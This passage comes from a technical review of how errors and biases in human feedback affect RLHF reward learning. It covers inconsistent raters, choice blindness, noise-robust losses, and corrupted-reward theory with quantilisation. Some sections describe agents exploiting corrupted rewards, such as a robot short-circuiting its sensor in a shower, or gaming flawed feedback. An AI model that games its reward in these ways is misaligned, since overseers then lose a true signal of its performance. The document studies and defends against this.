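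Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot answers. In about 20 percent of the 683 pairs they found, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a "Hello" and the chatbot's standard greeting in reply at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers examined 44 cases with a gap of at least 15 points and attributed 25 to the person having no preference and 14 to a preference made up on the spot. Because they chose these cases for their inconsistency, the counts don't describe ratings in general.

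In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and answered clear-cut items consistently. These filters exclude the least attentive annotators, but a person can pass a check and still skim the paragraph about boron. The greeting is better evidence against inattention, since reading "Hello" takes no concentration. All these figures come from scores out of 100, and Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores, so the figures probably overstate how unstable comparisons are.

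In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators also rated harm 13 points lower on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

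### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13 percent of cases, and many explained in detail why they had picked a face they had rejected. This effect is known as *choice blindness*.

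Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people doing a typical RLHF task. Fifty participants recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot replies from a public Anthropic dataset. On four trials, the next page showed the reply they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. The page showed only that reply, without its label, so they had to rely on memory.

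Participants failed to notice 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The reply swapped in for it said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The 91 percent figure overstates how often people failed to notice the swaps, because a swap counted as detected only if the written justification said that the reply was the wrong one. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had never objected but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications also fitted the reply that the person had actually chosen. Participants may have noticed something odd and assumed it was a software fault. Wu answers that a labelling platform would store the same label whether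 or not the person had silently noticed the swap.

The experiment shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence that the evaluator had a good reason for choosing, which matters to developers who ask for written reasons as a check on quality. The 91 percent figure is not an error rate for labels, and the experiment doesn't provide one, because an ordinary platform stores the choice when the person makes it and nobody swaps it afterwards.

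Many of the choices were probably close, and people have little to remember about a choice they made almost at random. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the original annotators.

### Leanings that evaluators share

When many people judge the same thing, their random errors tend to cancel out, but a bias that most of them share does not. Wu describes a 1977 experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and no one gave its position as a reason. Labelling platforms can counter this bias by shuffling the answers. Biases towards length, confidence and agreement with the user are harder to counter because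 these are properties of the answers themselves.

The evidence that human evaluators favour longer answers is mostly indirect. When Wu trained a reward model on the human labels in the Anthropic dataset, its scores correlated with answer length at 0.16, so length accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation. Part of this correlation may reflect quality, since longer answers can be more complete, and part may not come from the evaluators at all. Scores still rose with length after Wu reversed a random half of the labels, which left nothing to learn. Even a weak preference for length can matter when a policy is trained on the scores, because the policy can make all its answers longer.

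Casper and colleagues cite evidence that people give more positive feedback to answers that sound confident, even when the answers are wrong, but they do not say how much more. Confidence may explain part of the rise in approval that Wen and colleagues measured, but nobody knows how much, because their model's arguments also became more coherent.

The bias towards agreement is better established, because Sharma and colleagues found it, at moderate strength, in the large set of human comparisons described earlier. Casper and colleagues add that instructions can also bias evaluators. Evaluators who have to pick the answer that satisfies constraints such as harmlessness may come to prefer evasive answers that say very little.

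### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of three certified psychiatrists, who might be expected to do better than contractors, particularly in a field where mistakes can be fatal. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 messages from fictional people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or addiction. The psychiatrists practised together with the rating scales for 90 minutes, then each rated all 360 answers alone on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written them.

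The researchers measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or error. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists differed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers to people with ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

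Agreement was worst on the "boundaries" scale, which rated how clearly the answer stated the limits of what an AI can do. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement, was −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the answers a 2, and explained in an interview that only answers that explicitly reminded the user they came from an AI, not a professional, deserved a high grade. A second psychiatrist was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave an answer a 4, the first gave it a 2 in 96 percent of cases.

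Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists applied coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, one focused on safety, another on keeping the person engaged and a third on cultural context. The interviews support this for the boundaries scale. The evidence on the harm scales is harder to use because the paper says in one place that 5 is the best score on every scale and in another that a higher score means more harm. It is therefore unclear whether the strict psychiatrist found the answers the most dangerous or the least.

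The problem may also be smaller for RLHF than the low reliability suggests, because RLHF mostly uses comparisons. If one psychiatrist scored every answer a point lower than another, the intraclass correlation would fall, but the two would still agree on every comparison. Jafari and colleagues found large differences in strictness, so asking for comparisons might have shown more agreement, though not on the boundaries scale, where a psychiatrist who gives nearly everything a 2 expresses hardly any preference between answers.

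### Why evaluators disagree

Evaluators can disagree because of carelessness, a lack of skill or time, or different values. These causes need different remedies, but a single agreement figure cannot distinguish between them. Asking the same person again and giving evaluators more help can provide clues about the cause.

| Cause | If the same person judges again | If people get more time, training or information |
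|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The answer often changes | Little improvement, unless they also take more care |
| Lack of skill or time | The answer may change or stay the same | Answers converge |
| Different values | The answer mostly stays the same | Disagreement remains |

Incentives partly explain why some evaluators are careless. Casper and colleagues note that developers often pay evaluators by the item, which rewards speed, and that some workers now use chatbots to do these tasks. Even careful evaluators can lack the skill to catch errors. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, which Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators had unlimited time to check model-written summaries but still missed more than half of the critical errors.

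When evaluators disagree, it can be hard to tell whether they hold different values or have read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of people rating how "helpful" an answer is. One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each will give consistent ratings when asked again, and they will keep disagreeing, although they might want the same things from a chatbot. Clearer instructions would resolve this disagreement but not a real conflict of values.

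By these tests, the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries looks more like a difference in values than the other examples do. It survived training, it was regular, and the psychiatrists could explain it. Jafari and colleagues call the conflict irreducible, but a study of three people who rated each answer only once and had one 90-minute training session can't establish that.

### When agreement is the wrong goal

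If evaluators differ because of their values, a higher agreement rate can mean worse data. Suppose the developers of a mental-health chatbot replaced the strict psychiatrist with a second lenient one. Agreement would rise, but the chatbot would be no safer, and it would learn nothing from a clinician who worries about isolated users who may have nobody else to consult. Developers can create a similar problem when they first choose evaluators. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI selected evaluators for InstructGPT partly for their agreement with the researchers' judgements.

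Averaging ratings is not a neutral way to resolve disagreement. If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another a 2, the average is 3, and Jafari and colleagues object that this reflects no psychiatrist's actual view. They would rather preserve the disagreement and train on it, which raises the separate problem of how to combine the preferences of people who want different things.

Developers could use this argument to excuse any poor dataset by saying that people have different values. The scores of 10, 50 and 100 for one greeting did not reflect different values. Before developers attribute a disagreement to values, they should at least check that each evaluator gives the same answer when asked again.

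Asking about facts and values separately also helps. Two attentive people should almost always agree on whether an answer tells the user that it comes from an AI, and if they don't, someone has made a mistake. The psychiatrists were divided on whether every answer ought to do so. The boundaries scale combined both questions in a single number, so it was impossible to tell from its low reliability how much of the disagreement was about what the answers contained and how much was about what they should have contained.

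## How much do wrong judgements limit what is learned?

Any large set of comparisons contains some wrong answers. Their number matters less than whether they favour a particular kind of behaviour, because random errors mostly cancel out with more labels but a shared bias does not.

### Random flips

Let $P$ be the probability that an evaluator who makes no slips prefers clip 1, and let $e$ be the chance that any answer comes out the wrong way round. In the training data, clip 1 then wins with probability

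$$P_{\text{obs}}=(1-e)P+e(1-P)=(1-2e)P+e.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$P_{\text{obs}}-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(P-\tfrac12\right).$$

If each judgement is flipped with probability $e$, and $e$ is below one half, the same clip remains favoured but its lead shrinks. When $e$ is 20 percent, for example, a 70 to 30 split becomes 62 to 38.

The sampling error of a percentage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels. Flips therefore multiply the number of labels needed by about $1/(1-2e)^2$. This estimate applies to close pairs, which need the most labels even without flips.

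| Flip rate | Share of the lead that remains | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 50% | none | no number is enough |

The 2017 method assumes that 10 percent of answers are random. Half of those are right by chance, so the flip rate is 5 percent. Ibarz and colleagues kept this assumption and write the corrected probability as $0.9P+0.05$, which is the formula above with $e=0.05$.

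### Correcting for a known flip rate

With enough labels, the better clip wins most comparisons in every pair that evaluators have judged. The plain Bradley-Terry formula can still put the clips in other pairs in the wrong order, because it underestimates large gaps more than small ones. If 10 percent of judgements are flipped, no clip can win more than 90 percent of the time, which the formula converts to a gap of only $\ln 9\approx 2.2$ points.

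Suppose clip A is truly 6 points better than clip X, clip Y is 3 points better than X, and clip B is 2.5 points better than Y. A is then half a point better than B. If evaluators compare only these three pairs, the formula puts A 2.2 points above X, Y 1.8 above X and B 1.7 above Y. B therefore ends up 3.5 points above X and 1.3 ahead of A, and more labels on the same pairs would not change this. Fitting the labels with $0.8P+0.1$ instead of $P$ recovers the true gaps.

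Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a loss for reward models trained on flipped labels. If $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and $a=e/(1-e)$, the loss is

$$-\ln\frac{\exp(\Delta)+a}{\exp(\Delta)+1}=-\ln\big[(1-2e)P+e\big]+\ln(1-e).$$

The last term is a constant, so this is the 2017 correction with an adjustable flip rate. Wang and colleagues reversed some of the labels in public datasets and trained reward models with and without the correction. Each reward model picked the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 compared the pick with the language model's default answer. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the pick.

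| Labels reversed | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary loss | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B, corrected loss | 82.8% | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Dialogue, Qwen 3 1.7B, ordinary loss | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Dialogue, Qwen 3 1.7B, corrected loss | 67.6% | 61.8% | 58.2% |

At 43.9 percent, picking answers with the reward model was worse than not picking at all. The correction also helped when nobody had reversed any labels, presumably because the original data already contained errors.

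Developers rarely know the flip rate. Wang and colleagues prove that assuming too high a rate is safe, but their proof requires that one answer in each pair is always better. If people are genuinely split 70 to 30 and the developer assumes 40 percent flips, the corrected formula cannot predict a win rate above 60 percent. Training will then keep widening the gap between the two scores because the predicted win rate stays below 70 percent.

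Another correction changes the loss instead of the predicted probability. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced it for direct preference optimisation, and the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L-e\,L_{\text{rev}}}{1-2e},$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss for a label and $L_{\text{rev}}$ the loss for its reverse. Averaged over the flips, this equals the loss on correct labels. The division by $1-2e$ also magnifies chance variation, so the extra labels are still necessary.

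### Errors with a direction

The flip formula also covers systematic error if $e$ can differ between kinds of pairs. Where evaluators are wrong more often than right, $e$ is above one half, so $1-2e$ is negative and the worse answer is expected to win. The table shows how likely the better of two answers is to win most of the labels if evaluators who made no errors would prefer it 70 percent of the time.

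| Number of labels | No errors | 20% reversed | 75% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 92% | 80% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 99% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

In the last column, collecting more labels only makes the wrong result more certain.

Uneven error rates can do systematic harm even when all are below one half. For example, suppose better accuracy and better style are each worth 2 points. Evaluators find accuracy hard to check and get 40 percent of accuracy comparisons wrong, but only 5 percent of style comparisons. With unlimited labels, the plain formula assigns 0.3 points to accuracy and 1.7 to style. The more accurate answer still scores higher when style is equal, but training will favour style over accuracy whenever the two conflict.

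Differences between people can distort the reward in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, describes a common remedy, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability $\beta$ for each annotator. A fixed $\beta$ doesn't suit someone who is reliable on some prompts and careless on others, so newer models let it vary with the type of prompt.

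### Both kinds of error in the Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues made their simulated evaluator mislabel pairs at different rates and found that the contractors' error rate of 5 to 10 percent did little harm in most games but significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge. Most games may have suffered little because 6,800 labels with that many errors are still worth about 4,400 to 5,500 correct ones. Pong needed far fewer simulated labels than that.

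Montezuma's Revenge was probably more sensitive to wrong judgements because points are rare in it. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 pairs differ in score, and evaluators wrongly state a preference in one in ten of the ties. The data will contain about 100 meaningless preferences and at most 20 real ones. The meaningless ones would cancel out in a very large dataset, but a few thousand labels may be too few for that.

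In Pong and Breakout, the contractors' preference for hitting the ball rather than scoring probably did more harm than random errors did. More human labels still helped in Pong, where play improved significantly when the number rose from 3,400 to 6,800. A systematic error limits how good the agent can become, but more labels can help until it reaches that limit.

### Corrupting labels on purpose

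After the choice-blindness experiment, Wu tested how much corruption a reward model can tolerate by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 10 to 50 percent of about 160,000 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset. The reward models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion.

Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in 8,552 unaltered test pairs. DeBERTa's gap halved when 16.3 percent of the training labels were swapped, and Gemma's halved at 32.6 percent. Accuracy, the usual measure, is how often the preferred answer scores higher, and it changed little at first. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent. It dropped to chance only at 50 percent, where the labels contain no information.

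Wu concludes that ordinary checks miss the damage. But random flips shrink the reward gaps between answers even if the order of the answers stays the same. For close pairs, the gap is multiplied by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the share of judgements flipped. It should therefore halve at 25 percent flips, which lies between Wu's two results. A smaller gap does little harm in itself, because developers can rescale the reward, as in the 2017 method.

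However, with 10 percent swaps, DeBERTa also gave a different order from the uncorrupted model in 11.3 percent of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6.1 percent of pairs became wrong and 5.2 percent became right. Some of these changes might also have occurred between two models trained on the original labels. Errors in the test labels also make any decline look smaller, since they multiply the true fall in accuracy by the same factor of $1-2e$.

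The swaps added to errors already in the dataset, which Wu estimates at 10 to 15 percent. That estimate may be too low, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators 63 percent of the time, which implies an error rate of about 25 percent if both groups erred equally often and independently.

To see the effect on a policy, Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and judged the picks with the uncorrupted model. With 50 percent swaps, picking did not improve the answers. The learned reward still rose with the number of answers, because the highest score tends to rise as more answers are scored, even when the scores are meaningless.

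*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, the score fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when a quarter of the training labels were random and to 0.757 when half were. If the labels were simple two-way choices, making half of them random would amount to flipping 25 percent of them.

Errors did much more harm when Wu concentrated them on close pairs. Swapping the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu considers errors on close pairs more realistic, because people are least sure of their choice when two answers are close. But the test is harsher than real indecision, because an evaluator who guesses gets half the close pairs right, whereas Wu introduced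 a systematic error by swapping all of them.

### A separate error rate for each answer

Error rates in real feedback vary. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts usually produce more disagreement than simple ones. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate an error rate for each answer. Their labels are yes-or-no verdicts on single answers, such as a user's "like", rather than comparisons.

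For an answer $x$, let $\mu(x)$ be the chance that people reject it if it is good, and $\nu(x)$ the chance that they approve it if it is bad. The program replaces each label $r$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\frac{r-\nu(x)}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)}.$$

On average this equals the correct label. If both error rates are 20 percent, a 1 becomes 1.33 and a 0 becomes −0.33.

Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to determine these error rates. If people approve a certain kind of answer 30 percent of the time, the answers could be bad and misjudged 30 percent of the time, or good and misjudged 70 percent of the time. CleanRM uses a small set of trusted labels, 5 percent of the training data, to decide between such explanations. It adjusts the estimated error rates until the corrected labels match the trusted labels of similar answers, then trains the reward model with a loss that corrects for those rates.

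The table shows how much of the variation in the correct test labels each reward model explained. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than always guessing the average label.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

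Better reward models also led to safer policies. Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 on the safety benchmark HarmBench after training on CleanRM's reward, compared with 0.665 without the correction. However, Pan and colleagues generated the errors with a program, and real mistakes may follow less regular patterns. CleanRM also needs its trusted labels to be correct, so it would not help if the experts who supply them have the same blind spots as everyone else.

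It is still unclear which correction works best. CleanRM corrects the loss, much as *Provably Robust DPO* does. When Pan and colleagues corrected the predicted probability instead, the result on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.232. Wang and colleagues found the opposite. For their Llama reward models, correcting the loss was barely better than making no correction. The two teams used different kinds of labels, and each was testing its own method against a rival.

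Some methods also handle systematic errors well. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to answer length, which created a bias towards short answers. Its method, GAPO, ranked test pairs more accurately than other noise-resistant methods, both with this bias and when labels were reversed at random.

### When any reward might be wrong

Trusting some of the labels is an assumption, and learning from faulty feedback always requires one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove this for a general model in which the environment has finitely many states. Each state $s$ has a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes only

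$$\hat R(s)=C_s(R(s)),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can alter the reward differently in each state. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always shows 1. Human error can fit the same model, for instance when evaluators approve of a robot hand that only seems to grasp.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment and its true rewards. They prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

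The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which the true reward is $1-R(s)$ and the corruption turns $1-r$ into whatever it turned $r$ into before. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and therefore behaves the same way. If it collects a true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it collects $t-G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ be the most and $m$ the least that any agent could collect in the first world. The most that an agent could collect in the mirror world is then $t-m$, so the agent's regrets in the two worlds are

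$$M-G\qquad\text{and}\qquad (t-m)-(t-G)=G-m.$$

They add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is half of $M-m$ or more. Since $M-m$ is the greatest possible regret in the first world, applying the argument to the world where $M-m$ is largest proves the theorem.

Comparisons have the same symmetry. The formula $(1-2e)P+e$ gives the same result if we replace $P$ with $1-P$ and $e$ with $1-e$. A win rate of 62 percent fits a true preference of 70 percent with 20 percent of judgements flipped, or a true preference of 30 percent with 80 percent flipped. Corrections for label noise rule out the second explanation by assuming that $e$ is below one half.

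Everitt and colleagues say the theorem is not surprising, because with unlimited corruption the observed reward has no connection to the true one. Their next result is more worrying. They allow only two corrupt states, make good states plentiful and let the agent go anywhere and stay there. Even so, an agent that maximises the observed reward can lose almost all the reward it could have earned, up to 0.99 per step if 100 states might be corrupt. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can lose just as much. If it cannot find out which states are corrupt, it will typically settle on one state, which may be corrupt.

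### Feedback from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is there, so it gets no evidence against the false reading in the shower. A person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. They prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can reach every state and can get feedback about each one either from a place known to be safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than $2q$ places, of which at most $q$ are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer.

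Evaluators who judge clips in an office give feedback from a different place than the robot, and a short circuit in the robot's sensor would not affect them. However, the proof assumes that errors depend on where the feedback comes from, not on what it is about. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption natural for faulty sensors, but say that human misjudgements probably require different ones. Seven people watching the robot hand through the same camera would count as only one place. Seven cameras would meet the proof's condition if no more than three gave a misleading view.

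### Random choice among good options

If feedback from elsewhere isn't available, the agent can pick at random from all the options above some threshold of observed reward, instead of always choosing the highest. Jessica Taylor proposed this method, called *quantilisation*, in 2016. In the earlier example of the table-wiping robot, rubbing one clean spot had the highest learned reward and made up 0.1 percent of early clips. Wiping the whole table had the next highest and made up 14.9 percent. Picking at random from the top 15 percent of those clips would select rubbing once in 150 times. The average intended reward would be about 8.9, compared with 1 for a policy that always rubs.

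Everitt and colleagues calculate how well this works if at most a fraction $f$ of states is corrupt. They again assume that the agent can stay in any state it likes and that good states are common, so that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of states has a reward of $\delta$ or more. If the agent picks at random from the states whose observed reward is at least $\delta$, at most a fraction $f/(1-\delta)$ of its choices is corrupt. Its average true reward is therefore at least

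$$\delta\left(1-\frac{f}{1-\delta}\right),$$

which is highest at $\delta=1-\sqrt f$, where it equals $(1-\sqrt f)^2$. If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step. The loss can reach 0.19 at 1 percent and 0.53 at 10 percent.

They also tested the idea in a small grid world. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. The table shows the average true reward per step for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises the observed reward, and for random choice with the best of three thresholds.

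| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

Results for random choice varied widely between runs, because an agent that happened to pick the corrupt tile stayed there.

In most real tasks, an agent can't earn reward by staying in one place and has to choose among whole policies. Many high-scoring policies may then exploit the same fault. The boat in CoastRunners, for example, could approach its lagoon in many ways, so choosing among them at random would not help. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a version that chooses among policies with different sources of reward, but it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

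Random choice helps only if good options greatly outnumber overrated ones. This may be the case when the overrated option is a short-circuiting shower or an odd way of rubbing a table, but it is less likely when most evaluators share a bias. If they prefer flattery, many of the highest-scoring answers will be flattering, so a random choice from among them will often be flattering too.

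## What do comparisons leave open even when nobody errs?

Better evaluators would not remove every gap in what a program can learn from comparisons. Suppose an evaluator sees everything that happened, understands it and has time for unlimited questions. Each answer still records only which of two options is better, and choosing a policy often depends on how much better it is.

### Sure things and gambles

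Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed outcome worth 10 points and an even chance of outcomes worth 0 or 100. The gamble is worth 50 on average, so the agent should take it. If the best outcome were worth only 15, the gamble would be worth 7.5 on average and the agent should take the guaranteed 10. An evaluator who always picks the better of two outcomes gives the same answers in both cases, so no number of these comparisons can settle which choice is right.

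Oddly, a less decisive evaluator solves the problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards fit unlimited data of different kinds. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the evaluator sometimes picks the worse trajectory, and does so more often the closer the two are in value. The share $P$ of comparisons that trajectory 1 wins against trajectory 2 then gives the difference between their total rewards,

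$$G_1-G_2=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $\beta$ measures how sharply the evaluator distinguishes between values. The table uses $\beta=0.05$.

| Comparison | Win rate if the best is worth 100 | Win rate if the best is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome against worst | 62% | 62% |
| Best outcome against middle | 99% | 56% |

Skalse and colleagues prove that such win rates for complete trajectories determine the reward, apart from changes that do not affect which policy is best. One is potential-based shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, since it shifts the total reward of every trajectory equally. Another is changing the reward for steps the agent can never reach, which matters if somebody reuses the learned reward in a new environment where those steps are possible.

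Skalse and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose the evaluator always knows which outcome is better but presses the wrong key 10 percent of the time, however large the gap in value. The better outcome then wins 90 percent of the time in every pair. If all pairs come up equally often, the plain Bradley-Terry formula puts the middle outcome exactly halfway between the other two, whether the best is worth 15 or 100. An agent trained on that reward would be indifferent between the sure thing and the gamble.

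Asking evaluators to compare gambles avoids the reliance on noise. If an evaluator finds the middle outcome exactly as good as a 10 percent chance of the best and a 90 percent chance of the worst, the middle outcome's reward must lie a tenth of the way from the worst outcome's to the best's. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between gambles over trajectories determine the total rewards up to their scale and an added constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

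### Trade-offs without chance

The size of rewards and penalties can matter even when nothing is random. Suppose a robot can leave a room by a direct exit, which loses 10 points, or by a detour of two steps. The detour is better if each step loses 4 points, but the direct exit is better if each step loses 6. An evaluator who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the exit in both cases. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use small examples of this kind in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* to prove that the ranking of short clips may not determine the best policy.

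Comparisons of equally long clips also cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. This is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, but not if reaching the goal ends the attempt. An agent that receives −1 per step hurries to the goal, while one that receives +1 per step stays away to keep collecting reward. Knox and colleagues found that learning failed badly in their grid worlds until they added a workaround. They suspect that this problem partly explains why researchers so often give every attempt a fixed length, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

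Training a language model involves similar trade-offs between prompts, because improving some answers can make others worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give the example of one model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that has slightly better style on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the correction is worth far more. They prove that no algorithm can always pick the better model if it learns only which answer is better on each prompt. Two developers could agree about every pair of answers and still want different models if they weight the prompts differently.

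Win rates could in principle reveal those weights, but an answer with an obvious spelling mistake and one with dangerous medical advice might both lose nearly every time. Most datasets also compare each pair of answers only once, so the program has to infer win rates from similar pairs.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO trained on these amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for ordinary DPO. In a full training run, the two methods gave the preferred answer about equally often. The version trained on amounts did better when the researchers weighted the answers by importance, and worse on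 pairs that differed only in style.

The payments were hypothetical, and people may not pay in proportion to how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each labeller's amounts by the spread of that labeller's amounts, which makes rich and poor labellers comparable but removes any real difference in how strongly they feel.

### Judging the result or the decision

The usual formula assumes that people choose between clips by the reward collected in each. Knox and colleagues give an example in which that seems wrong. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Only the second has collected a penalty, so the formula favours the first, but most people would probably prefer the second.

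They propose that people judge how good the agent's decisions were. Their measure is *regret*, here for a single clip. If each action has a certain outcome, it is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that an agent could still collect from situation $s$. Suppose every step costs 1 point and a van is five steps from its destination. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away both cost 2 points. The first clip has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$ and the second a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$.

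To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van crosses a grid, with every reward and cost expressed in dollars. Fifty people who had understood the task then gave 1,812 preferences between clips. The regret model predicted these preferences better, with a test loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model was very accurate, since even a loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving people's actual answers a probability of about 57 percent.

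With between 18 and about 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had picked some of the clips specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than acting at random without those clips.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge the quality of decisions but the program treats their answers as comparisons of total reward. In the simplest case, the program learns a "reward" of zero for the best action in each situation and a negative one for any other. For the van, a step towards the destination gets 0 and a step away gets −2. An agent that maximises this total still takes the best route. If the destination moves, the true rewards per step still apply, but the learned reward leads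 the van to the old destination because it describes good decisions only in the original layout.

Developers can also try to get people to answer as the program assumes they will. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) looks for ways to do so. The 2017 instructions to judge only what the clips showed already encouraged this.

### Goals and irrationality

Both of Knox's models assume that evaluators pursue their goals fairly competently. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a program can learn about people's goals without assuming anything about their competence. Lang and colleagues cite the paper's general result when discussing evaluators' beliefs.

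They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is whatever procedure, biases included, turns the person's goals into behaviour $\pi$. So $p(R)=\pi$. Even an observer who knows $\pi$ completely can explain it in very different ways:

- The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do.
- The person wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it.
- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.

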